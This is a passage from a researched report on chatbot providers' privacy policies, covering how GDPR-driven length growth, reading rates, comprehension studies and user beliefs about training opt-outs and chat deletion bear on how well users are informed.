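Better evidence comes from 2018, when the GDPR started to apply to thousands of companies at once. Wagner found that policies mentioning the GDPR grew by an average of 928 words between March and June of that year, while other policies grew by 159. Amos and colleagues found the same pattern in a different collection: policies containing phrases typical of the GDPR gained an average of 136 lines in the first half of 2018, and the others gained 15. Companies that mention the GDPR may be larger or more international than those that don't, but a difference of nearly 800 words within three months is hard to explain without the GDPR.

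*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018), an analysis of 6,278 English-language policies, suggests that the extra words brought some benefit. More policies covered the required subjects, especially policies from the EU, but some did so without the detail that the law requires.

Other laws add their own text. Policies that mention California's CCPA grew by 1,104 words in the six months around its introduction in January 2020, while the rest became slightly shorter. Providers can deal with this in several ways, and each has a cost for the reader:

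- Anthropic put a section for Brazilians into its general policy, which everyone else has to skip.
- OpenAI publishes separate regional policies. Each is shorter than a worldwide one would be, but people first have to find the right one. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2026) opens by sending Europeans to another policy and people in Korea to an addendum.
- Some providers stop naming the law. OpenAI renamed its section on "California privacy rights" to cover all US states and replaced the name of the California act with "local law". One text now fits every state, but Californians have to know which law protects them.

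### Do regulators ask for too much?

Linklaters blames regulators for much of the length. It points out that UK and EU authorities have fined companies partly because their notices did not name every recipient, specify the countries that receive data, or describe exactly what the company keeps and for how long. Companies then write longer notices to protect themselves if they are investigated. Linklaters calls the result "compliance theatre" because it thinks hardly any customer wants this detail.

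Linklaters advises companies that have to write these notices, so it has an interest in the argument, but its figures support part of it. The Information Commissioner did not sell customers' data or depend on advertisers, yet its notice was more than four times as long as OpenAI's. If the regulator can't describe its own use of personal data briefly, a company with hundreds of millions of users will struggle to do so.

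Linklaters also gives the BBC's notice a reading grade of 7.6, against an average of 13, and compares it to the Harry Potter books. The BBC is subject to the same Article 13 as the other public bodies. It has less to explain than a chatbot company because it doesn't train a model on private conversations, but a chatbot company could still write short sentences. The legal duty can explain how many subjects a policy covers, but not how a company writes about them.

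Linklaters also concedes that campaigners read the notices of large technology companies closely and file complaints when they change. Detail that most customers have no use for can still help them if someone else acts on it. That is a reason to keep the detail somewhere, though not necessarily in the document that every user has to open.

### Moving text to other documents

Length counts also leave out text that providers have moved to other documents. In August 2025, 52 of the 115 supplementary documents were current, alongside ten current privacy policies. More than half of the 52 were Anthropic's, including 24 help articles. Mistral moved its definitions, its list of outside providers and its text on cookies out of the main policy. In February 2025, xAI did the same with its text on Europeans' rights.

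Splitting a policy across linked documents lets a company revise one addendum without changing the main policy, and the Working Party recommended layered notices. But readers who follow the links have more to read in total and must work out which page answers their question, as King and colleagues had to with OpenAI's six documents. The practice is older than chatbots. Amos and colleagues found that more than 20% of websites had a policy linking to at least one other privacy policy.

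This makes the growth of OpenAI's policy harder to judge. Some of the added text covers information that users previously had to find in the help centre, which is an improvement despite the higher word count. A provider could also get a better score for length by moving half its policy to another page.

### Who benefits from vague wording?

Wagner concludes that privacy policies fail users and serve the owners of websites. If so, companies would be choosing to be vague, and they have a clear motive. As Amos and colleagues explain, the United States left companies largely free to decide what they disclose, and the Federal Trade Commission then checked whether those disclosures were accurate. A company that promises to delete logs after 30 days can therefore get into trouble for keeping them longer, while one that promises to keep them "as long as necessary" is unlikely to. This gives American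 lawyers good reason to prefer flexible wording, and most of the large chatbot providers are American.

European law removes part of this advantage, because vague wording can break the GDPR. Some wording outside the policies still protects the provider. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services they examined disclaimed any assurance about the quality of the service, whether or not the user paid. OpenAI's terms also state that the privacy policy "does not form part of these Terms", which probably makes it harder for a user to treat a broken statement in the policy as a breach of contract.

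Edits to the policies have both weakened and strengthened their privacy commitments. Mistral first wrote that it used "best practices" to filter personal data out of its training material, then changed this to "good practices". It also deleted a promise of "commercially reasonable efforts" to de-identify data before training. OpenAI added "only" to a sentence about how its vendors may store personal data, which limits what they can do.

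Tao and colleagues suggest more innocent reasons for vague wording, though they did not test them. A provider can't predict exactly what its model will do with personal data, it may want one text that remains valid when laws change in several countries, and its products change so quickly that a precise statement could soon be wrong. Copying probably plays a part too, because a lawyer who adapts a competitor's paragraph also takes on its vague wording. A passage about feedback in xAI's policy of October 2024 closely matches one that Anthropic used in March 2023, and Alibaba seems to have borrowed it too.

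These explanations work best where the company doesn't know the answer. OpenAI can't know which features it will launch next year, so "from time to time" is reasonable. But it does know that training is on by default, which countries its vendors store data in, and that contractors read some conversations. The law requires more detail on those points, and the company's convenience is a more likely reason for vague wording about them, even if nobody meant to mislead anyone.

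Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, studied a large sample of German privacy policies and found that companies responded to the GDPR by disclosing more without writing more clearly. They had expected this because a regulator can easily check whether a policy contains a required item, but readability is a matter of judgement and so is difficult to enforce.

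In a chapter summarising the research, Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato report that German companies' privacy policies became less readable on average after the GDPR. But companies complied better with the rule on readability if their industry had already drawn more attention from regulators, or if the local regulator had more money. These companies are not AI providers, and better-funded regulators may differ from the others in more than budget. Still, if the law's demands alone made the policies so hard to read, a regulator's budget should make little difference.

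## Do people read the policies, and do readers understand them?

Few people open privacy policies, and those who do spend a minute or two on them on average. People who answer questions about a policy with the text in front of them typically get between half and three-quarters right. Researchers have to test understanding separately, because website logs record only who opened a policy and for how long. Most of the evidence comes from websites and apps other than chatbots.

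### Opening a policy

*Does anyone read privacy notices?* (2018), by the law firm Linklaters, reports figures, mostly for 2017, obtained from ten British public bodies through freedom of information requests. About one in 2,500 visitors to the broadcaster Channel 4's website opened its privacy notice. The rate was about one in 14,000 at the British Library and one in 200 at the Information Commissioner. At all nine bodies that counted visitors, fewer than 1% opened the notice.

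These shares are low partly because someone checking a museum's opening hours has little reason to look at its privacy notice. People have more reason to look when they buy something or open an account, but few do. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a study that tracked the browsing of more than 90,000 American households, in which only one or two of every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement. The team found no similar field study of privacy policies.

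In the best-known experiment on sign-up, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network they had made up. Of these, 74% chose "quick join", which let them agree to the privacy policy without opening it. On a consumer law blog, Sovern notes that the participants were undergraduates and quotes a clause in the terms of service that assigned their first-born child to the company. York University's *service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022) reports on a later version, in which 77.6% skipped the policy and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney. Students may be less careful with a social network in a class than with their own accounts, but the software shoppers were spending their own money and far fewer of them looked.

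### Minutes claimed and seconds spent

People report more reading when asked about their own habits. In mid-2024, Mori, Ito and colleagues asked 449 Japanese crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, whether they read privacy policies (*Evaluating LLMs Towards Automated Assessment of Privacy Policy Understandability*). About three-quarters said they read them when registering for a service. About 70% said they skim them, and 7% said they read them thoroughly. Participants in *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) rated how often they accept terms before reading them on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), averaging 7.06.

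The observed times are short. NameDrop participants who did open the policy spent 73 seconds on it on average, according to the researchers' submission to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Linklaters' figures for public bodies are similar:

| Public body | Words in the notice | Seconds needed at 300 words a minute | Seconds visitors spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Ombudsman Service | 154 | 31 | 36 |
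| Financial Conduct Authority | 524 | 105 | 85 |
| NHS England | 797 | 159 | 61 |
| Bank of England | 1,291 | 258 | 71 |
| University of Manchester | 1,576 | 315 | 79 |
| British Library | 3,420 | 684 | 76 |
| Information Commissioner | 4,598 | 920 | 162 |

Notices ranged from 524 to 3,420 words, but their length made almost no difference to how long people spent on them. Simpler wording didn't help noticeably either. People spent about 90 seconds on average, enough to read 450 words at 300 words a minute, or less than a tenth of OpenAI's August 2026 policy. That average could include a few careful readers and many people who left at once, and some visitors may only have wanted a contact address.

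It is therefore fair to say that people skim the policies they open. The claim that they usually open one at sign-up is harder to believe, although Japanese crowd workers may behave differently from the students. Many people seem to answer such questions with what they think they should do. The interviewees in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), who used general chatbots for mental health support, often advised others to read privacy policies but rarely did so themselves. Not reading policies is also sensible for most people. The Behavioural Insights Team cites an estimate that reading every policy a person encounters would take about 200 hours a year.

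### An early study of people reading chatbot policies

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2024) describe *Natural Language but Omitted?* as the first user study of people reading chatbots' privacy policies and user agreements. The researchers, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, surveyed 27 chatbot users, whose average age was 22.7, and interviewed 15 people. They recruited participants on campus through referrals from other participants. The paper gives a total of 42 participants, but its table of their backgrounds adds up to 39.

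The researchers chose 14 general-purpose chatbots, 11 of them Chinese, including Baidu's Wen Xin Yi Yan. The others were ChatGPT, Pi and Coral. Each session took about an hour and followed the same order:

1. The participant read a randomly chosen user agreement quickly, as they would in daily life, and answered questions about it.
2. They read the same agreement in detail and answered questions again.
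3. They repeated both steps with a privacy policy.

Participants answered questions about what they remembered and what they thought was important, first from memory and then with the document open. They also rated their own understanding and the document's effectiveness from 1 to 7.

| Average rating out of 7 | After quick reading | After detailed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Own understanding of the privacy policy | 3.48 | 4.81 |
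| Own understanding of the user agreement | 3.22 | 4.85 |
| Effectiveness of the privacy policy | 3.93 | 4.76 |
| Effectiveness of the user agreement | 4.07 | 4.69 |

After the quick reading of the policies, participants usually said fewer than 100 characters about them, and few mentioned privacy protection. After the detailed reading, they said about twice as much and mentioned cookies, policy updates and transfers abroad more often, but few mentioned training or who can access the data. Of the 15 people whose attention the researchers recorded during the detailed reading, six noted data collection, six noted retention, four noted deletion and none noted training.

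Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to inattention, and participants did complain that the text was tedious and hard to remember. Some participants may also have said nothing about training because their document contained little about it. When the researchers sorted the contents of 12 chatbot privacy policies, they found a passage on training and service improvement in only three, and a passage on training information in three.

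Ten of the 15 interviewees still had privacy concerns after the detailed reading. Six felt they had no real choice about either their data or accepting the terms, and one said that "sacrificing the personal information seems mandatory". Four didn't trust the company, partly because they saw nobody supervising it. Four found the explanations of data processing too vague, and two worried about third parties.

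The paper describes these concerns as persisting despite "full understanding", but the researchers didn't check whether people's answers were correct. They measured how much people said and how well people thought they had understood. The detailed reading also always came second, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the text twice and knowing the questions. Lasting concern doesn't show that someone misread a policy, because a person who correctly understands that a provider trains on her chats has more reason to worry than one who missed it.

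The study is still an early sign that even young, educated, frequent users who are asked to read carefully can overlook the use of data for training. It provides little evidence about European policies, because most of the documents were Chinese.

### Tests on OpenAI's own documents

Two later studies tested how well people understood OpenAI's documents by counting correct answers. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. Participants marked 11 statements based on OpenAI's published policies as "true", "false" or "unsure", including "ChatGPT's privacy policy guarantees that personal information is anonymized." The researchers counted "unsure" as wrong. The average score was 36%, even though 161 of the 224 had an academic education and a third worked in IT.

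Participants did not see a policy during the survey, so the score reflects what they already knew about ChatGPT, wherever they had learned it. The researchers collected the answers in early 2024. People whose employers had rules on using AI scored higher, perhaps because the rules came with training or prompted them to look things up.

*Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (Méndez and Such, 2026) seems to be the only study that has shown people a real chatbot policy and scored their answers to questions about it. Its 454 participants, all adults in the UK, saw either OpenAI's European policy of February 2024 or TikTok's policy, in one of five formats, including plain text.

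Participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on the policy. They then judged eight statements as true or false, and could go back to the policy to check. Four statements concerned clearly stated facts, such as whether the company collects location data, and four required interpretation, such as whether law enforcement agencies can access all of a user's data. Accuracy with an animated version of the policy was about the same as with most of the other formats.

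The experiment compares formats well but is a weaker guide to how well Europeans understand OpenAI's policy. Participants were split across two policies and five formats, so only about 45 people saw OpenAI's policy as plain text. The tested version had about 2,900 words, just over half the length of the August 2026 version, and did not have to explain ads. Nobody appears to have tested the current version, another chatbot provider's European policy, or any of these policies in a language other than English.

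### What readers get wrong in other policies

Research on other companies' policies is much more extensive. For *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (2015), Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues asked privacy experts, graduate students of law and public policy, and crowd workers nine questions about the policies of shopping, news and entertainment companies. The three groups largely agreed on some points about collecting and deleting data, but differed most on sharing. Experts also disagreed with one another, which suggests that some of the wording had no single clear meaning.

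Tang, Shoemaker and colleagues (2021), in *Defining Privacy*, tested the vocabulary. They asked 800 Americans to choose the right meaning of technical terms found in privacy policies, and the average participant got just under 40% right. Several of the misunderstandings bear directly on chatbots:

- Asked what "privacy policy" means, 71% chose an answer that promised data protection, confidentiality or consent. With the label "data use policy", only 39% chose a wrong answer.
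- Only 40% knew that a company can sometimes link "de-identified" information to a person, and 43% knew this about "anonymized" information.
- People with a technical background did only slightly better, at 42% against 38%, though they chose "I don't know" much less often.

OpenAI uses "de-identified" for the copies of chats that it may keep after a user deletes the originals. Readers who think the word means "impossible to trace" will underestimate the risk from those copies. The term means the same in a chatbot's policy as in a shop's, so readers who misunderstand it in a shop's policy will probably misunderstand it in a chatbot's too.

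Mori and colleagues tested how the structure of a policy affects understanding. They wrote a policy for a fictional step-counting app and made four harder versions of it. Each of their 449 participants read one version and answered seven questions, with the text available. The average score was 63%.

| Change to the policy | Share who answered the affected question correctly |
|---|---|
| Data types and purposes in separate lists, with no links between them | 6.5% |
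| Information about one use of data spread over distant sections | 15% |
| Vague purpose, "to provide the basic functions of the service" | 26% and 17% (two questions) |
| Reference back to an earlier section in place of the details | 35% and 51% (two versions) |

OpenAI's policy shares some of these features, such as listing data types for personalisation without matching them to purposes. In the experiment, the correct response to such a list was that the policy doesn't say which data serve which purpose, but most participants inferred a connection. Mori and colleagues' participants also tended to check only the section that looked most relevant. A reader who did the same with OpenAI's policy would be unlikely to work out that contractors may read her chats, because the statements that show this are in different sections.

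Long sentences and double negatives had little effect on scores. Participants who read a version with these problems scored 74%, compared with 72% for those who read the original. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* tested 749 internet users on six companies' policies and also found that people did not answer more accurately when a policy had a better readability score. Tang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people with enough schooling for the text still answered only about half the questions correctly. Shortening sentences is worthwhile, but these results suggest that chatbot providers would help readers more by putting related facts together and saying which data they use for each purpose.

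In another study by Reidenberg and colleagues, which Tang and colleagues summarise, ordinary readers often thought that a policy's silence on a practice left the matter unclear, while experts more often concluded that the company was allowed to do it. This finding applies less well in Europe, where silence doesn't mean a practice is allowed, because Article 13 of the GDPR requires companies to state their purposes for using personal data.

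The percentages themselves should not be applied to chatbots, which have different users and different policies. Tao and colleagues expect misunderstandings to be worse with chatbots, because conversations feel intimate and people may not realize that long-term memory can bring up old messages. That seems plausible, but they did not test it.

### What a score depends on

Scores also depend on which answer options a survey offers. Suppose a ChatGPT user knows the answers to four of Nirschl and colleagues' 11 statements and has no idea about the other seven. If she answers "unsure" to those seven, she scores 36%. If the survey had offered only "true" and "false", she would have guessed about half of the seven correctly and scored about 68% with the same knowledge. Méndez and Such offered only "true" and "false", so someone who guessed every answer would average 50%.

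The choice of questions also affects the results. Tang and colleagues mostly tested terms that people had misunderstood in a pilot study, and based the wrong options on mistakes made in that pilot. Their 40% is therefore weak evidence about how well people understand technical vocabulary in general. Mori and colleagues had to decide how much a reader should infer. For the policy that mentioned "basic functions", they expected readers to work out that these include counting steps, and marked "cannot be determined" as wrong. For the policy with unconnected lists, "cannot be determined" was the right answer, so a reader who accepted only what the text states would do badly on the first policy and well on the second.

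Paid participants read under unusual conditions. Méndez and Such paid £2.25 for an 18-minute study and kept people on the policy for 90 seconds, longer than most NameDrop participants chose to spend. Researchers also remove careless respondents, as when Tang and colleagues rejected 359 of 1,159 people for irrelevant or incoherent answers. Both practices probably raise scores above what ordinary users would get at sign-up. But paid workers also hurry. Only 55% correctly answered a question about security measures in Mori and colleagues' original policy, although the answers used nearly the same words as the text. Most of those who got it wrong had found the correct section.

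When participants can look back at the text, the test measures whether they can find and interpret a passage. That is close to the requirement in Article 12 of the GDPR that information be intelligible. But the woman in Leeds will not have OpenAI's policy open when she types a question about her numb hand. She will rely on what she remembers or believes, which is closer to what Nirschl and colleagues measured. A provider's users could do well on the first kind of test and still do badly on the second, since most of them never read the policy. Agreeing to a policy does not show that users understand it either. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), 97.3% of parents who fell short on a quiz about a policy still consented to it when nothing required them to try again.

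### Using language models as test readers

The Working Party suggested that companies test their notices on user panels, but panels cost money and policies change every few months. Mori and colleagues therefore examined whether language models could be used to find the passages that people misunderstand. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same seven questions, ten times each for every version of the policy. GPT-4o did best, with 85.2% of its answers correct, compared with 63.0% for people.

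A model's mistakes are more useful than its score for finding passages that readers misunderstand. In eight combinations of question and policy across the five versions, most people answered incorrectly. GPT-4o got five of those eight wrong and none of the others, so every passage it failed on was also a problem for readers. It missed the other three problems, which came from a reference to an earlier section and from technical terms. For example, the model could interpret "ISO 27001 certification", but many people didn't know what it meant.

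GPT-4o also had trouble with tables and links to other pages when the researchers tested it on the policies of 19 real Android apps. OpenAI's policy has many of both. The researchers judged GPT-4o's answers against the developers' own data labels, which may not be accurate.

Asking a language model to imitate an ordinary reader may not correct for its extra knowledge. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) found that a model playing the part of patients overestimated how well people understand long hospital discharge summaries. Length is a particular problem for people. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), even researchers checking shops' policies overlooked statements in long texts and in menus that hide details until someone clicks.

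The models in Mori and colleagues' experiment date from mid-2024, and today's models are much more capable. That could make them worse at finding passages that confuse people, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will flag fewer of those passages. A provider could still use a model to find contradictions and gaps before publishing a policy, but would need to test the policy on real readers to find out whether they understand "de-identified".

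## What do users believe happens to their conversations?

Many users are broadly aware that providers may train on their conversations, but a large minority think that opting out or deleting a chat also removes what the model has already learned from them. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews in which people answered without a policy in front of them, relying on what they had picked up from the app, the news or friends, and sometimes on guesswork.

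### A survey about an invented chatbot

The most direct test is *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Nearly all had used ChatGPT, and about 70% had a university degree. The researchers, four from University College London and one from Google, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They left privacy out of the study's title and description to avoid attracting people unusually interested in it.

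The team invented a chatbot called ConvoGenie and drew its chat window and settings page, using common features of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Participants saw these pictures and predicted what the settings would do. Some people in an early trial did not know what "model training" meant, so the researchers added a short definition at the start of the survey.

One setting was labelled "Chat history and training". Participants chose one of three effects of turning it off:

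- 114 people (54.0%) expected no further training on their data, but thought that patterns the model had already learned would remain.
- 76 people (36.0%) expected no further training and thought that the learned patterns would disappear too.
- 21 people (10.0%) expected the company to go on training on their data.

The first answer is right for the large providers. The survey offered no "don't know" option, so some participants must have guessed. Only 10% chose the last answer, so if the guesses were spread evenly over the three answers, at most 30% of participants guessed. At least a quarter of participants would then have really believed that a model forgets when its user opts out.

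The test was also fairly lenient, because people could choose the right answer without knowing any of the exceptions. The woman in Leeds might correctly say that opting out stops future training without knowing that giving a response a thumbs up can make the whole conversation available for training.

### What people expect deletion to do

Participants then considered two buttons, "Delete all chats" and "Delete account", and estimated when each of several things would happen.

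| Expected result | Immediately | Within days | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After deleting chats: the chats are permanently deleted | 76.4% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| After deleting chats: learned patterns leave the model | 31.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 47.4% |
| After deleting the account: the chats are permanently deleted | 71.1% | 11.9% | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| After deleting the account: learned patterns leave the model | 33.1% | 12.8% | 8.1% | 46.0% |

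Three-quarters of participants expected a deleted chat to be permanently erased right away, but OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete it. The delay is harmless for many people, but it matters to someone who deletes a chat because she fears a court or an employer might ask for it next week.

The second row is more worrying. About 53% expected the model to forget deleted chats sooner or later, while 36% expected this after opting out. The word "delete" may suggest a more thorough removal, though the two questions also had different formats. Deleting chats was the most common protective step in the survey, which means many people rely on a step that protects them less than they think.

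Participants gave seemingly conflicting answers about deletion. When Malki and colleagues described ten situations and asked whether each was possible, 98% said that information used to train a chatbot could stay in the model after someone deletes the original. Many of them had just predicted that ConvoGenie's delete button would clear the model. They may have thought the company's button would deal with this problem, or they may not have connected the two questions. Describing a risk in a survey can also make it seem obvious to people who would not have thought of it themselves.

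### Plausible, familiar and worrying

For each situation, the researchers also asked whether participants had ever thought about it before and how much it concerned them. Seven of the ten bear on what providers disclose:

| Situation | Thought it possible | Had thought about it before | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 99% | 76% | 9% |
| The model keeps information after deletion | 98% | 52% | 30% |
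| Company staff read chats | 91% | 40% | 25% |
| The authorities use chats as evidence | 93% | 46% | 29% |
| The company sells health insights from chats to advertisers | 92% | 39% | 52% |
| The company sells financial predictions to credit agencies | 80% | 20% | 59% |
| A cyberattack leaks chats and names | 94% | 52% | 63% |

Only 84 of the 211 regular users (39.8%) had ever thought about staff reading chats, a practice that both OpenAI and Google disclose. This measures whether people had thought of it, which is slightly different from whether they had read or heard about it.

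Training worried people least, but the researchers doubt that this reflects an informed judgement. They suspect that participants took "training" to mean improving an app in some general way, and did not picture a model that might memorise and repeat their words. This would explain why concern was about three times as common when participants were told that the information would stay in the model. But people may also understand training and object only to the information staying in the model, which they cannot undo.

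### How many know about the opt-out?

Participants also ticked which of eight privacy measures they had ever taken. On average they ticked 1.4.

| Measure | People | Share of 211 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or cleared their chat history | 66 | 31.3% |
| Removed personal information from a message | 57 | 27.0% |
| Read about chatbots' use of data in blogs, articles or forums | 55 | 26.1% |
| Read the privacy policy or terms of use | 50 | 23.7% |
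| Opted out of training | 15 | 7.1% |

The share of people who said they had read a policy, 23.7%, is far higher than the rates in website logs. The researchers suggest that some people counted FAQs or short summaries as policies. Half of those who had read about chatbot privacy elsewhere had never read a policy.

Only 61 people (28.9%) knew before the survey that they could opt out of training. The paper reports that three-quarters of them, or 41 people, had not opted out, but its other counts imply 46, which is three-quarters of 61.

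A larger British survey suggests that awareness is lower still. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults who closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. In June and July 2024, they questioned 906 of these adults who used a chatbot at least weekly.

| | Grosse and Ebert | Malki and colleagues |
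|---|---|---|
| Sample | 906 weekly users in the UK | 211 monthly users in the UK |
| Aware of training on chats | 35.8% knew that companies could do this | 75.8% had thought about it before |
| Aware of an opt-out | 14.1% | 28.9% |

In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 53.8% did not know whether their data could help improve a model, and another 10.5% believed it did not. In the same survey, 76.5% were not sure that an opt-out existed.

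Both teams recruited through Prolific and most participants in both used ChatGPT, so differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Malki and colleagues had just explained what training is, and asking people whether they have "ever thought about" something invites a yes from anyone who finds it familiar. Grosse and Ebert let people answer that they were not sure, and most did. Their figures are probably the better guide to what users would say unprompted, although they are more than two years old and millions of people have since seen notices such as Anthropic's pop-up.

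### Mistaken ideas about how chatbots work

Some of these beliefs come from misunderstanding the technology. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhiping Zhang, Jia and colleagues (unrelated to the Tsinghua study of policy readers) examined real ChatGPT histories and interviewed users. According to Malki and colleagues' summary, many interviewees thought ChatGPT looks up answers much as a search engine does. People who think this have little reason to expect that a model could memorise their words and reproduce them later. The interviewees found such risks too abstract to worry about.

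The search-engine idea has since become partly true, because chatbots now often search the web before answering. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students at a London university use one that does, Copilot, which is built into Microsoft's Edge browser. The students thought aloud while looking up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planning a weekend visit, then answered questions about trust and privacy. Most pictured Copilot as running a search and summarising the results, which the researchers call surprisingly close to how it works.

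That understanding is good enough for judging an answer, but it doesn't cover what happens to the questions users type. None of the 20 participants asked during the session what would happen to their data. Many thought the best way to get a useful answer was to give Copilot as much detail as possible. One student did not realise that asking for halal restaurants could reveal her religion until the interviewer raised privacy.

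When asked whether they trusted Copilot with their data, the students were largely unconcerned, including those who doubted that the data would stay within Microsoft. The only use they clearly disliked was advertising. Pandit and colleagues found that Copilot's terms allowed this use in November 2025. The 20 students were young, 17 were women, and all were new to Copilot, so the study is better evidence of how such beliefs form than of how common they are.

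People also have trouble working out who receives a conversation when other companies are involved. Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed users and creators of custom versions of ChatGPT for *Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators*. According to Nirschl and colleagues, some participants thought only OpenAI collected the chats, others thought the creators did, and a few feared that partner companies received them for commercial profiling. OpenAI does warn about outside companies, but it does so on a help page.

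### Opt-outs that people do not understand or believe

American users also have trouble with the wording of the controls. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 354 US adults who used chatbots at least monthly for emotional support. They first sorted the privacy controls in 87 chatbot apps into nine types. Each participant then read short descriptions of four types, such as control over whether conversations train the model, and rated how each would affect their willingness to use a chatbot and how protected they would feel.

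Participants rated deleting conversations best and the training opt-out worst for protection. The odds of a high protection rating were about a quarter as large for the opt-out as for deletion. The published comparison is with deletion, so it does not show that an opt-out makes people feel less safe than having no control at all. But some participants wrote that the opt-out had made them aware of a threat they had not considered.

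One person could not tell whether training would affect "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". The two are easy to confuse in ChatGPT, which has both a memory that affects one user's answers and a training process that affects later models for everybody. Another person did not see how the company could use the data without identifying her.

"Local-only processing" caused even more trouble. It means that the model runs on the user's own device, so conversations need not leave it. This control confused 33 people, probably about one in five of those who saw it. One thought it let her continue a conversation on another device, and another thought it was about speed. Ordinary users may well do worse, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more checks on the meaning of the controls.

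People did not always trust a control they understood. In their comments, 121 of the 354 (34.2%) doubted that the controls would work as promised, even though they had been instructed to assume each was available exactly as described. Forty of the 121 also said such controls would help them open up.

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), based on interviews with 18 women who had looked for sexual and reproductive health information, found even more distrust. Fifteen of them thought the company would probably keep copies of anything they deleted. In Malki and colleagues' survey, only 5.2% said that deleted chats would never be permanently deleted. The American women were discussing an intimate subject with an interviewer, while the British participants were looking at a picture of a "Delete all chats" button, and either difference could account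 for much of the gap. The interview sample was also much smaller.

### Beliefs compared with what providers say

Trusting and suspicious users are both only partly right. The right-hand column below refers to OpenAI, whose policies applied to most participants in these studies.

| Belief | Who held it | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out makes the model forget | 36% of 211 UK users | Opting out covers new conversations |
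| A deleted chat is erased at once | 76% of the same sample | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Deleting chats clears them from the model eventually | 53% of the same sample | No such promise, and de-identified copies may remain |
| The company keeps copies after deletion | 15 of 18 US women | True for up to 30 days, and longer for some copies |
| The policy guarantees anonymity | Up to 90% of 224 Europeans who used ChatGPT at work | Removes identifiers from training data "wherever possible" |
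| Training affects only the user's own chatbot | Some of 354 US users were unsure | Training develops later models for everyone |

Nirschl and colleagues report that 90% mistakenly believed in the guarantee, but they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so that figure must include everyone who admitted not knowing. The same applies to the 84% they report as wrongly thinking that OpenAI vouches for the security of online communication. Even if a third of the 90% were only unsure, a majority would still have believed in a guarantee that OpenAI did not give.

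Most wrong beliefs about opting out and deletion favour the provider, because they make a setting seem more powerful than it is. People who hold them will feel safer than they should and may tell the chatbot more. Distrustful users who are sure that the opt-out does nothing will not use it, and will lose a protection that OpenAI has promised them. A sentence or two next to the switch could correct both groups, who are unlikely to find the explanation in a policy.

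### Why worried users do little

Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for people saying they care about privacy but not using the tools that would protect it. The competing explanations are that people may not know about the tools, may value convenience more, or may be resigned, meaning that they care but think nothing they do will help.

Part of the paradox arises because privacy settings don't show whether people protect themselves in other ways, such as never telling a chatbot their surname. When Malki and colleagues asked an open question about what would help people protect their privacy, 67 participants described things they could do themselves, mostly withholding information. When asked what they would share if it were relevant to the task, 93% ruled out banking details altogether, but only 21% ruled out health information, such as a question about a numb hand.

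Concern also seems to reduce use a little. Nirschl and colleagues measured 224 participants' concern using six statements about online privacy, and it averaged 3.88 out of 5. The more concerned participants used ChatGPT slightly less often at work (r = −0.14, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). This correlation explains about 2% of the variation in how often they used it. The relationship was stronger (r = −0.23) among people whose employer had no rules on AI, and it disappeared among those whose employer had rules.

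#### Not knowing

Lack of awareness is the explanation that the data can best separate from the others. In Malki and colleagues' sample, 150 of the 196 people who had not opted out of training had not known that they could. This is enough to explain why about three-quarters of the group did not opt out.

Most users would probably leave training on even if they all knew they could turn it off. Of the 61 who knew, 15 had opted out, or about a quarter. If the other 150 opted out at the same rate once they knew, about 37 more would do so, and the total would rise from 7% of the sample to 25%. That is probably too high, because people who look for a privacy setting tend to be the ones who want to use it.

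Worried people don't seem to inform themselves either. Nirschl and colleagues found almost no correlation between how concerned people were and how many of 11 statements about ChatGPT they got right (r = 0.01). They measured concern about the internet in general, so asking about concern over ChatGPT itself might have given a different result. Still, providers can't assume that the users who care most will find the help pages on their own.

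#### Not being worried

Some people who leave training on are not worried about it. Only 19 of the 211 were quite or very concerned about training, and 15 had opted out, but the paper does not report how many people were in both groups. If the groups largely overlapped, there would be no paradox about training, because few users mind it and most of those who do had opted out. Otherwise, most of the worried users had done nothing.

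In the paper, the odds of opting out were about 18 times as high for people who used several chatbots as for those who used one, and about 7.5 times as high for people who used chatbots for work as for those who did not. Only 15 people opted out, so these ratios could be very different in another sample.

#### Convenience

Convenience explains some decisions much better than others. It is a good reason to type in personal details, because vague questions get vague answers, as six of Malki and colleagues' participants complained. Some of the students in London described a trade-off between privacy and convenience, and strongly favoured convenience. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict people's privacy choices, summarises a survey about chatbots in group chats, which found that even highly aware users typically kept using the chatbots because they were useful.

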